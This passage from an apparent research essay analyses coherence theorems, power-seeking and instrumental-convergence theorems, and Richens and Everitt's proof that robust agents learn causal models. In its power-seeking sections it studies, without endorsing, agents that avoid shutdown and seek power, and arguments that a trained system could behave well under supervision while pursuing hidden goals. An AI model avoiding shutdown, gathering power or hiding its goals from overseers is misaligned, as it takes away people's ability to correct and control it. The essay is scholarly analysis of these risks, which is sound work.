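which is impossible. So the absence of dominated choices can make an agent look like a maximiser each time it acts, without giving it one utility function that holds across all of its runs.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

So far, outcomes have been things like jobs and pizzas, but an outcome can also be an entire history of observations and actions. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) shows that every deterministic policy then maximises expected utility for some utility function. For example, suppose a robot twitches in a fixed, senseless pattern, and a utility function assigns 1 to every history in which all the robot's actions fit the pattern and 0 to every other history. The robot always gets 1, so it maximises expected utility. Unlike a constant utility function, which makes every policy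 optimal, this one makes only the robot's own behaviour optimal.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that any observed behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, because the agent could have one that rates its actual history above all others. Maximising a utility function in this sense therefore doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

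Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the original argument's logic but holds that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still creates pressure towards goals, even if it doesn't guarantee them. But this pressure can exist only if some behaviour counts as incoherent, and no behaviour does if outcomes are whole histories.

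The academic who pays to go round in a circle shows what is missing. If histories are outcomes, "A after three swaps" is different from "A from the start", and the academic might simply enjoy changing jobs. Now suppose that an outcome consists only of the job and the amount of money left, m. The three swaps then require

u(A, m) < u(C, m − 1) < u(B, m − 2) < u(A, m − 3).

The academic must therefore prefer less money in the same job. No utility function that increases with money allows this preference, so the behaviour is now incoherent. Both restrictions are necessary, because someone who likes giving money away could make all three swaps without contradiction.

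The restrictions are hard to justify. *Why Subagents?* describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. We can remove the apparent inconsistency by treating "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different outcomes, but we could remove any other inconsistency in the same way. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. He argues, for example, that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one has been money-pumped. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of decisions.

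What an actual agent cares about is a question of fact that the axioms don't settle. A delivery robot, for example, might care only about where the parcels end up, or also about the route it takes. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) similarly suggests that, for advanced AI, working out what goals a system is likely to develop sometimes matters more than having a formal model of how it makes decisions.

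### Preferring simple utility functions

Another remedy is to allow any outcomes but prefer simple utility functions. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues (2018) do this by describing a system either as a "device", by listing its response to each input, or as an "agent", by giving the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each kind of description is, given the system's behaviour. They illustrate the method with objects that move around a small grid.

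We can see why this helps by counting bits. Suppose a robot moves between 1,000 rooms and chooses one of four directions in each. A table of its choices takes 2 bits per room, or 2,000 bits. Now suppose that from every room the robot takes a shortest route to room 417. Specifying the goal takes about 10 bits, and a program that finds shortest routes takes perhaps 500. If half the rooms have two equally good directions, recording which one the robot picks takes another 500 bits. The total is about 1,010 bits, which is 990 fewer than the table. If each extra bit halves a description's prior probability, the goal-based description is about 2⁹⁹⁰ times as probable as the table.

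If a robot's direction in each room was picked at random and then fixed, the table still takes about 2,000 bits. Shah's construction also gives this robot a utility function, but the function has to include the whole table, and the route-finding program adds 500 bits. The table alone is now the shorter description, so we have no reason to attribute a goal to the robot.

This kind of minimality limits only an observer's description, so a robot could still pursue a very simple goal with an enormous lookup table.

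Simplicity doesn't sharply separate following a rule from pursuing a goal. "Always go north" takes only 2 bits as a rule, and "get as far north as possible" is hardly longer as a goal, so which is simpler depends on the length of the route-finding program, which in turn depends on the language we use for the descriptions. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids losses. An academic who values each change of contract at 2 has a very simple utility function, but will pay a fee of 1 per change to cycle through the same contracts forever.

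The larger limitation is that no coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids losses has a simple utility function. Without a limit on what counts as an outcome or on how complex the utility function can be, every deterministic policy maximizes some utility function, including policies that perform terribly. Such a limit can rule out some policies, but money-pump arguments don't prove that an agent maximizes a utility function within the limit. Researchers have to test that against the agent's behaviour, as they now do when they fit utility functions to the choices of language models.

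One way to check is to try predicting the robot's behavior. After watching the robot in 100 of the 1,000 rooms, an observer who guesses that it is heading for room 417 can predict much of what it will do in the other 900. The observer can't use Shah's function to predict what the robot will do in those rooms, because writing the function down requires already knowing what the robot does there.

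## Power-seeking theorems

Knowing that an agent maximises some utility function tells us little about what it will do, because the function could be almost anything. Power-seeking theorems give conditions under which many different functions lead to the same action. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents would pursue survival, resources and a few other things because these are useful for a wide range of goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for optimal policies in Markov decision processes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many agents that are not optimal. Neither theorem requires minimality in any sense.

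### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions R, each of which assigns a number to every state. V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from state s, if reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its value. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a high one. The power of a state is then

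POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the expectation is over reward functions drawn from D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the parcel robot has finished its round. It can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to the library and the kitchen, then stay in one of those rooms for good. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the corridor led to 99 rooms, its power would be 0.99.

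Under a distribution that rewards only being off, however, "off" has the most power. The action that leads to the most power is also not always the one most often optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. This can happen because power averages how much the agent can achieve, while the fraction counts only how often an action is optimal.

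The definition also assumes the agent can find the optimal policy. We wouldn't say that everyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, even though some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant based on the policies an agent knows. Their example has five end states, and reaching two of them takes one exact action out of an astronomical number. With the same random rewards as before, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 when it learns to reach the three easy end states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five.

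### What "most reward functions" means

The main theorem holds for any distribution, and even for a single reward function. A permutation of a reward function reassigns the same rewards among the states. "Most reward functions favour B over A" means that, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly favour B as strictly favour A. Leaving out ties, at least half of the permutations therefore favour B.

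Suppose we average reward over the long run without discounting, so only the end state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the end states. The table shows the choices of a robot that maximises reward, one that minimises it, and a "satisficer" that picks at random among the end states worth at least 3.

| Off | Library | Kitchen | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
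| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off | Corridor | Either |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off | Corridor | Either |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Corridor | Corridor | Either |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Corridor | Corridor | Either |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Corridor | Off | Corridor |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Corridor | Off | Corridor |

The maximiser takes the corridor in four of the six cases, whichever three distinct rewards we use. If an assignment makes "off" the best end state, swapping the reward for "off" with either the library's or the kitchen's makes the corridor the better choice. Each assignment that favours the switch therefore gives two that favour the corridor, and no two swaps produce the same assignment.

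The swap relies on a symmetry in the environment. An option here is a record of how often the agent visits each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues say that one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. The agent's other useful options must also avoid all the states involved, since otherwise a swap could change their value too.

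An optimal agent that doesn't discount therefore tends not to stay forever in any one given state, whether that state is shutdown or another. In the example, four of the six assignments also lead the maximiser to avoid the library, and four lead it to avoid the kitchen. In ordinary environments, an agent can pass through most states on the way to somewhere else, but it can't pass through shutdown, so an agent that won't end up in shutdown must avoid it completely.

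Discounting can reverse the count. The switch takes effect after one step, but the robot needs two steps to reach a room because it spends one in the corridor. No relabelling makes these histories match, so the theorem no longer applies. Suppose γ is 0.5, and that "off", the corridor, the library and the kitchen have rewards of 10, 9, 7 and 0 in some order, with the reward of the starting state held fixed. Pressing the switch is worth the reward for being off. Entering the corridor is worth half the corridor's reward plus half that of the better room. Pressing the switch is better in 14 of the 24 possible assignments. Turner and colleagues have a version that holds at every discount rate, but it requires the options to match step by step, a condition they call hard to satisfy.

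### Replacing optimality with retargetability

The argument from swapping rewards requires only that the robot's choice change when the rewards change places, not that the robot choose the best end state. The minimiser, which does as badly as possible, also takes the corridor in four of the six cases. The satisficer favours the corridor in two cases and is equally likely to choose either option in the other four. Despite these ties, it also satisfies the definition of "most" because it never favours the switch.

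Turner and Tadepalli call the required property *retargetability*. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a decision rule leads to an outcome in the set X, given a parameter θ such as a reward function. The rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each θ, there are n permutations that meet three conditions whenever they act on a version of θ that makes A more likely than B:

- Each permutation produces a parameter that makes B more likely than A.
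- That parameter is still in the set of parameters under consideration.
- Different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

The main inequality then holds for every θ:

(number of permutations of θ with p(B) > p(A)) ≥ n × (number with p(A) > p(B)).

Each parameter that favours A corresponds to n parameters that favour B, and no two of these are the same, so the proof again works by counting. For the reward-maximising robot, n is 2. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that larger sets of options would produce stronger tendencies, and Turner and Tadepalli used this inequality to prove it.

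The theorem covers agents that sample a few options and take the best, agents that choose at random from the top fraction of options, and "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which choose each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its utility. More generally, it covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options and not on their labels, provided that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one.

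An agent can be "retargetable" even if it ignores its reward, because the definition restricts only what happens when a parameter makes the agent favour A. A robot that picks one of the three end states at random, whatever its reward, uses the corridor two thirds of the time. No parameter makes it favour the switch, so it counts as retargetable, as does a robot that always takes the corridor. A robot that always presses the switch is not retargetable, so ignoring reward exempts some agents from the theorem but not all.

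What the agent chooses among also matters. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with five actions at the start. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If rewards are assigned to actions, an agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward will die under most assignments, because it will choose something other than climbing down. If rewards are assigned to later outcomes, most assignments favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes.

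They also use the game to argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. DQN, an early algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards it receives for collecting items, so permuting those rewards can't redirect it to other rooms. A better algorithm might find a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values makes it leave. This is a good reason to expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, but a single swap guarantees only that the algorithm favours leaving under at least half of the permutations that don't produce a tie between leaving and staying.

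### Small regret is not enough

A bound on regret can't replace retargetability. Suppose the robot with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 presses the switch whenever doing so loses at most 5 in reward. Its worst-case regret is 5, and it switches itself off under four of the six assignments. A smaller bound doesn't restore the theorem, because for any positive bound, some reward functions let the robot press the switch under every assignment. For example, a bound of 0.2 allows this when the rewards are 10, 9.9 and 9.8.

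The minimiser, by contrast, has the largest possible regret and still obeys the theorem. The theorem depends on whether the agent's mistakes are symmetric. The lazy robot treats "off" differently from a room with the same reward, whereas the minimiser considers only the rewards.

### A count is not a probability

Turner and colleagues compare their definition of "most" to a vote in which each permutation gets one vote. They point out that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count gives a probability only if all the permutations are equally likely, as they would be if the rewards were independent draws from the same distribution. In that case, the robot has a 2/3 chance of preferring the corridor.

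A preference for simple goals can cancel or reverse this result. Suppose the corridor leads to 1,024 rooms, and each possible goal is to be in one particular end state. Describing a goal takes one bit to say "switch" or "corridor", and a corridor goal takes ten more to name the room. If each bit halves a goal's probability, "be off" has probability 1/2 and each room has probability 1/2,048, so the rooms together also have probability 1/2. The odds are therefore even, although there are 1,024 corridor goals and only one switch goal. If naming a room took one more bit, the odds would be two to one in favour of the switch. A different prior could instead strengthen the original tendency, for example if "stay on" were a very simple goal.

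Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers someone who helps an old lady across the street but could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most permutations of that person's values favour a crime, but adding more crimes to the list hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that an intelligent agent with a reasonable ability to learn values would likewise not acquire harmful ones just because there are many of them. He is right that we can't infer what an agent values from how many possible values are harmful. But his optimism about AI also depends on the claim that training would teach the right values well enough, which the theorems neither support nor refute.

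The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the robot's switch has a lamp that the robot can set to red, green or blue as it turns itself off. There are now three ways to be off and two rooms, so with five distinct rewards, 60% of assignments favour switching off. Thorstad describes a larger version called Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

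Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If Dreamland would work, designers have an easy way to stop agents from avoiding shutdown. If an intelligent agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, then its goals are not like a random permutation, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too. The second option seems more realistic to me, since few plausible goals depend on the colour of a lamp.

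### Goals that fit the training data

Training rules out many goals, so a better count would include only those that remain. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) calls these the training-compatible goals, meaning the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with the agent's training. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end.

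Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that reaches a new situation and can either shut down or carry on. Let n be the number of states that the agent can reach and keep returning to, often enough that its discounted visits to each add up to more than one. They prove that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is nine. In their set-up, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must therefore be higher than the reward for each of the n states, and swapping it with any of those rewards makes carrying on the better choice.

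The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. Suppose instead that every reward lies between −2 and −1, as it might if each step were penalized, and that γ is 0.99. Shutting down gives a return above −2, while carrying on forever gives a return of at most −99, so shutdown is optimal under every permutation.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. Conversely, the swaps preserve the agent's training behaviour only if it couldn't reach the new states during training. Otherwise, an agent with a goal that placed a large reward on one of those states would have gone there, so the goal would not fit the training behaviour.

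Their most important assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. The same assumption makes badly wrong predictions about ordinary learning. Suppose a network has learned to answer yes-or-no questions and there are 20 it has never seen. About a million sets of answers to those 20 fit its training equally well, so a uniform draw would almost never get them all right. Trained networks often generalise much better than that.

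Turner has since become more critical of such reasoning. Turner and Tadepalli had already warned that reward changes a network during training but need not become its goal. In a 2024 post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner attacked prominent counting arguments for deceptive alignment, the idea that a trained system might behave well at first so that it can pursue hidden goals later. One commenter replied that the best-known defenders of counting arguments don't endorse the version that counts functions. They may therefore avoid the mistake of counting functions, but they still need a reason to think that training gives similar weight to each of the things they count instead.

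*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and that the resulting rewards would reinforce those goals. This argument involves no counting and addresses what training selects, which the theorems leave out, but it presupposes a system that already has such goals and understands its situation.

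### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and asks what would follow. He assigns each possible world a random degree of desirability. These degrees are independent of one another, and their distributions have the same average and are symmetric around it.

In a one-off choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either. Suppose the robot's corridor led to a random room. The robot would then compare the reward for "off" with the average reward of the two rooms. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0, two would favour "off", two would favour the corridor, and two would produce a tie. The corridor's advantage in the original example therefore comes entirely from the robot's choice of room at the end of it.

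One of the three biases Gallow finds is that an agent with at least three acts to choose from is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, so it is less often extremely high. This bias is limited, because each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is one in four for three acts.

The agent also tends to prefer acts that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, it can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will take the first only 10% of the time. This tendency agrees with Turner and colleagues' results. In many decisions, the agent also tends to preserve its current desires, since changing them would mean basing its later choices on different desires. The 2025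 paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the related claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. In another example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing makes more choices possible, so an agent with random desires will probably play, all else being equal. Keeping options open can therefore conflict with staying alive. In a discussion of his draft, Gallow added that plans for gaining power are more numerous but also less predictable, so two of his biases have opposite effects, and he had no idea which would be stronger.

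### From keeping options open to taking power

An agent that keeps its options open doesn't necessarily take power from anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet formally understand when that would happen. Under their definition, a robot also gains power when it puts itself in a better position to help people.

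Thorstad distinguishes between power being useful for an agent's goals, the agent pursuing power, and the agent pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that countries can seek power without destroying all their competitors. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic objection that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous conclusion.

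*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that it may not let us predict much about how agents will behave. An agent often has to choose between gaining a little power and making direct progress towards its goal, and we can't predict that choice just from the fact that power is generally useful. On the paper's account, predictions should be better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would help with almost any goal, so an agent would have to give up much less of what it wanted to pursue it.

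## Causal models from robustness to distribution shift

Suppose a hospital moves a doctor to a ward where every patient has already had a new treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, so a symptom that used to indicate one disease may now indicate another. If someone tells the doctor about the treatment and the doctor then makes good decisions without trial and error, the doctor presumably knows how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

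Richens and Everitt use this as an example of a *distribution shift*, a change in how often different situations occur. They prove that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. The theorem relies on a very broad task family, in which the agent faces one decision problem in many altered versions of the same environment. It doesn't require minimality in any sense.

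### Causal models and interventions

A *Bayesian network* consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's "parents" are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ).

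The network is *causal* if it also predicts the effects of interventions. To predict what happens when someone sets a variable to a certain value, we delete that variable's table and keep the others. Suppose hot machines in a factory often have faulty bearings. A network with an arrow from heat to faults and one with an arrow from faults to heat can fit the factory's records equally well, but only the first predicts that heating a machine will make its bearing more likely to be faulty.

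A *causal influence diagram* adds a decision, which the agent controls, and a utility that depends on the decision and some of the other variables. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe.

A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others. It can force a value, add a constant or swap "yes" and "no". Richens and Everitt leave out interventions such as making faults depend on heat, because these would create a loop in a factory where faults cause heat. We would then need to know which one causes the other to say which interventions were possible. Richens and Everitt also use *mixtures*, which pick a local intervention at random with given probabilities.

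### What the theorems state

Richens and Everitt model the agent as a *policy oracle*, which takes the mixture of interventions that applies as input and returns a policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adopts the same definition and calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under every shift.

According to Theorem 1, an outsider who sees all these policies can work out every arrow and every probability table for the variables that affect utility, directly or indirectly. The theorem has four conditions:

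- The decision affects utility directly, but doesn't affect any other variable that utility depends on. This covers prediction and classification, but not most control problems.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment's variables. This excludes cases like the golfer whose ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter.
- The agent is optimal under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, even when someone hides some of its observations.
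- The probabilities and utilities are not among a set of exceptions with measure zero. Each exception requires some polynomial in these numbers to equal exactly zero.

The outsider must also know the utility function and have a list of the variables. Each variable must have finitely many values, and the list must include every common cause of any two variables on it. The outsider never needs to observe the variables.

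Theorem 2 replaces optimality with the assumption that the agent's expected utility is at most δ below the best possible in every shifted environment. The outsider can then recover an approximate model. The model's errors are at most proportional to δ when δ is small, and it may lack arrows for weak effects.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the causal model can find the best policy for any utility function of the same variables, under any of these shifts. If the model has small errors, the resulting regret is at most proportional to them. An agent that is robust at one task therefore reveals enough information to solve every other task of this kind in the same environment.

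### Recovering a probability

Suppose a monitor can raise an alarm about a machine's bearing. An alarm scores 1 if the bearing is faulty and −1 if it is sound, and staying silent scores 0. The monitor has no sensors, and 20% of bearings are faulty. An alarm therefore scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so an optimal monitor stays silent. From this silence, an outsider can infer only that at most half of the bearings are faulty.

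The outsider can learn more by asking what the monitor would do if someone sabotaged each bearing with probability q. The probability of a fault would then be 0.2 + 0.8q, and an alarm would be worth

2(0.2 + 0.8q) − 1 = 1.6q − 0.6.

This is positive when q is above 0.375, so the monitor starts raising alarms there. The outsider finds this point by trying different values of q. If p is the unknown proportion of faulty bearings, an alarm breaks even when q + (1 − q)p = 0.5, so

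p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q) = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2.

Richens and Everitt's algorithm does the same for more complicated environments. It starts with the intervention of interest and finds a second one that forces every variable to a fixed value and makes a different decision best. It then mixes the two interventions. The expected utility of each decision changes linearly with the mixing probability, so the ranking of any two decisions reverses at most once. The probability at which the best decision switches gives the difference between the two decisions' expected utilities under the first intervention.

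### Finding the direction of causation

Now suppose that half the machines run hot, and that bearings are faulty in 30% of hot machines and 10% of cool ones, so the overall rate is still 20%. To find out whether heat causes faults, the outsider asks the same questions about sabotage, but adds that someone has heated or cooled all the machines. The table shows the value of q at which an optimal monitor starts to raise alarms.

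| Change in temperature | If heat causes faults | If faults cause heat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| All machines heated | 0.286 | 0.375 |
| All machines cooled | 0.444 | 0.375 |

If the switching point moves, heat causes faults. If it doesn't, the outsider can conclude only that heat has no effect on faults, because the monitor's utility doesn't depend on heat in any other way.

Testing whether faults cause heat requires a utility that also depends on heat. Suppose raising an alarm yields 0.4 more utility if the machine is hot. The outsider asks about a mixture in which someone makes the bearing faulty with probability q, and otherwise makes the bearing sound and the machine cool. If faults cause heat, 75% of the sabotaged machines are hot, and the monitor switches when q is about 0.435. If they don't, only 50% are hot, and it switches when q is about 0.455.

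With more variables, the algorithm works backwards from the utility. It first recovers the tables of the variables that affect utility directly, then those of their parents, and so on. At each step it fixes the value of every variable that isn't on the path to the utility, so that only one table on the path is unknown. If the variable it is studying has many values, a local intervention keeps one of them and changes all the others to a single alternative, which leaves one unknown probability at a time. For variables that affect utility only through what the agent observes, the algorithm hides the agent's other observations.

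The example also shows why the factory's records are not enough to learn the optimal policy after a shift. Suppose someone heats all the machines and sabotages a third of the bearings. An alarm is then worth about 0.07 if heat causes faults and about −0.07 if faults cause heat. The records fit both cases, so a monitor that learned only from them would have to choose the same policy in both, and it couldn't be optimal in both. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to cope with such shifts involves a hidden causal discovery problem. The learner can solve it only with further assumptions or data, such as observations made after a shift.

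### How regret affects accuracy

Suppose now that the monitor is allowed a regret of 0.08 and, for the moment, that it never acts at random. In the original example, it can choose either action when an alarm is worth between −0.08 and 0.08, so it can switch anywhere between q = 0.325 and q = 0.425. The outsider's estimate of the fault rate then ranges from about 0.13 to 0.26. With a regret of 0.008, the estimate ranges from about 0.194 to 0.206, so the error is roughly proportional to the regret, as in Theorem 2.

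Regret can also prevent the outsider from detecting a real arrow. Suppose heat does cause faults, and the monitor switches at 0.34 when the machines are hot and at 0.40 when they are cool. Both choices keep its regret below 0.08. But a monitor in a factory where heat has no effect on faults could switch at the same two points, since both lie between 0.325 and 0.425. The outsider can't tell the factories apart and has to leave the arrow out. A stronger effect would move the switching points further apart, and the outsider could detect it despite the regret.

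The errors would be much larger if the 0.08 bound applied only to the average regret over all values of q from 0 to 1. The monitor could then switch anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.69, and the estimate could be anything up to 0.47.

A forum post, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, argues that the proof of Theorem 2 needs three more assumptions:

- The agent almost never randomises.
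- Its regret is small for each observation, and not just on average across observations.
- Its switching points are only slightly displaced versions of the optimal agent's.

The post leaves open whether these assumptions follow from the stated conditions. The monitor example shows that the first does not. When nobody sabotages the bearings, an alarm loses 0.6, so the monitor can raise one 13% of the time and still have a regret of only 0.08. It can randomise like this at every value of q, so it may have no clean switching point. The outsider could instead look for the point at which alarms become more common than silence. That point must lie between 0.275 and 0.475, which gives an estimate between about 0.05 and 0.31. In this example, the theorem still holds without the first assumption, but with a larger error.

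#### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested their algorithm on 1,000 environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They chose the direction of causation, the probabilities and the utilities at random. Their simulated agent chose the optimal option unless the other option was also within the regret bound, in which case it picked between them at random.

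The bound was a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a bound of 30%, the algorithm still found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Its errors seemed to grow less than proportionally with the regret.

These results are probably better than real agents with the same regret would produce. A monitor that tossed a coin whenever q was between 0.325 and 0.425 would stay silent about half the time in that range, so the algorithm would put the switching point at 0.375, the correct value. A monitor that stayed silent throughout the range would switch at 0.425, and its errors wouldn't cancel. The simulation also computed the agent's decisions from the true causal model, so it tested the recovery method and not whether trained agents have such models.

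### What happens with fewer interventions

Suppose the monitor is again optimal, but only under sabotage and not under changes in temperature. Only the first row of the table is now available, and it is the same in both columns. The outsider can still recover the fault rate of 20%, but can't find out whether heat causes faults, because the monitor can be optimal under sabotage without that information.

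Removing the mixtures loses less information than removing the interventions on heat, which the outsider needs to find out what heat does. If the outsider can ask only about sabotaging all the bearings or none, the monitor's answers show only that the fault rate is at most 50%. Adding questions about mixtures with q = 0.25 and q = 0.5 narrows this to between 0% and 33%, and getting an exact probability requires a fine range of mixtures.

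A small regret therefore makes the probabilities less accurate and hides weak effects, while a missing intervention can completely hide a strong one. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that their set of shifts is large, and they expect agents robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge but not a full model.

As they note, forcing all the variables and mixing the results can produce any distribution over the environment's variables. The bound must therefore hold under every distribution, including those that will never occur in practice.

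*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, an earlier post in the same series as the proof explanation, objects that hiding an observation isn't really a local intervention. Hiding it removes an arrow into the decision, whereas forcing the observed variable to a constant would also affect everything else that depends on it. The post considers the assumption fairly reasonable if the designers control what the agent sees. The assumption is then an extra condition on the experiment, but not a serious problem for the theorem.

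### Is the argument circular?

The *Illustrated Summary* also objects that a policy oracle is a poor model of an agent. A real agent has to detect changes with its senses, which are part of the world, while the oracle learns about each intervention from outside the causal network. The monitor has no sensors, yet it responds to sabotage and heating because someone tells it about them.

One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that this was unnatural, and repeated a reply from the paper. An agent that copes with shifts without being told about them could also cope if it were told, by ignoring the message. It would still meet the regret bound, so the theorem would apply to it. Adapting to unknown shifts is therefore strictly harder, and requires at least as much knowledge.

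The reply is valid, but it covers fewer agents than it seems to. If the monitor received no information about the interventions, it would have to raise alarms with the same probability in every case. Its regret would then be at least 0.5 either when all the bearings were faulty or when all were sound. No such monitor could meet a smaller bound, so the theorem would imply nothing about it.

An agent that isn't told about a shift can meet a tight bound only if its observations reveal what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies what agents' memory must contain when they have to infer a hidden change from experience.

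A deeper worry is that robustness to all these shifts nearly presupposes causal knowledge. To choose well when someone has heated the machines and sabotaged a third of the bearings, the monitor must in effect know whether heat causes faults. We could say the outsider asks causal questions and concludes from the monitor's right answers that it has causal knowledge.

Richens and Everitt were aware of this risk. Earlier work on *transportability*, which studies when conclusions from one environment carry over to another, shows what causal knowledge an agent needs if all its assumptions about the environment are causal. They point out that using this result to prove that agents need causal models would assume the conclusion, because neural networks have many other built-in tendencies that might be enough for transfer. Their own theorem places no limits on how the agent finds its policies. They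 also chose local interventions because one can define them without knowing which way the arrows in the causal graph point.

They add that the result is surprising because each policy depends only on the expected utility of the agent's decisions. Together, the policies still reveal how all the variables upstream of utility affect one another, including variables that the agent never observes.

The charge of circularity is logically mistaken, because the premise concerns only decisions and it takes a nontrivial proof to derive the full network from them. But the premise is nearly as demanding as the conclusion. The theorem shows what complete robustness would require and how to extract a causal model from an agent that had it. It gives little reason to think that an agent with ordinary, patchy robustness has such a model.

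### Whose model is it?

Richens and Everitt say that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. This makes the causal model recoverable, but not necessarily represented. The monitor, like the parcel robot, could be just a lookup table, and an outsider could still recover fault rates that aren't in the table.

The *Illustrated Summary* therefore finds the term "world model" in the paper's title misleading, and compares the result to recovering a utility function from an agent's preferences. It also points out that the recovered model depends on which variables the outsider chooses. One could question a person or a language model about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, or about dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. The two lists would produce different causal networks, and the person or language model may not use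 the concepts in either list.

This is a fair criticism of the title, but the method could still be useful. If the agent's decisions are not close to optimal, the same procedure could reveal its implicit causal beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

### Decisions that affect the environment

The monitor's alarm doesn't change the bearing or the temperature, but most actions change something that matters later. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such cases. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that optimal agents in these settings must also have learned a causal model.

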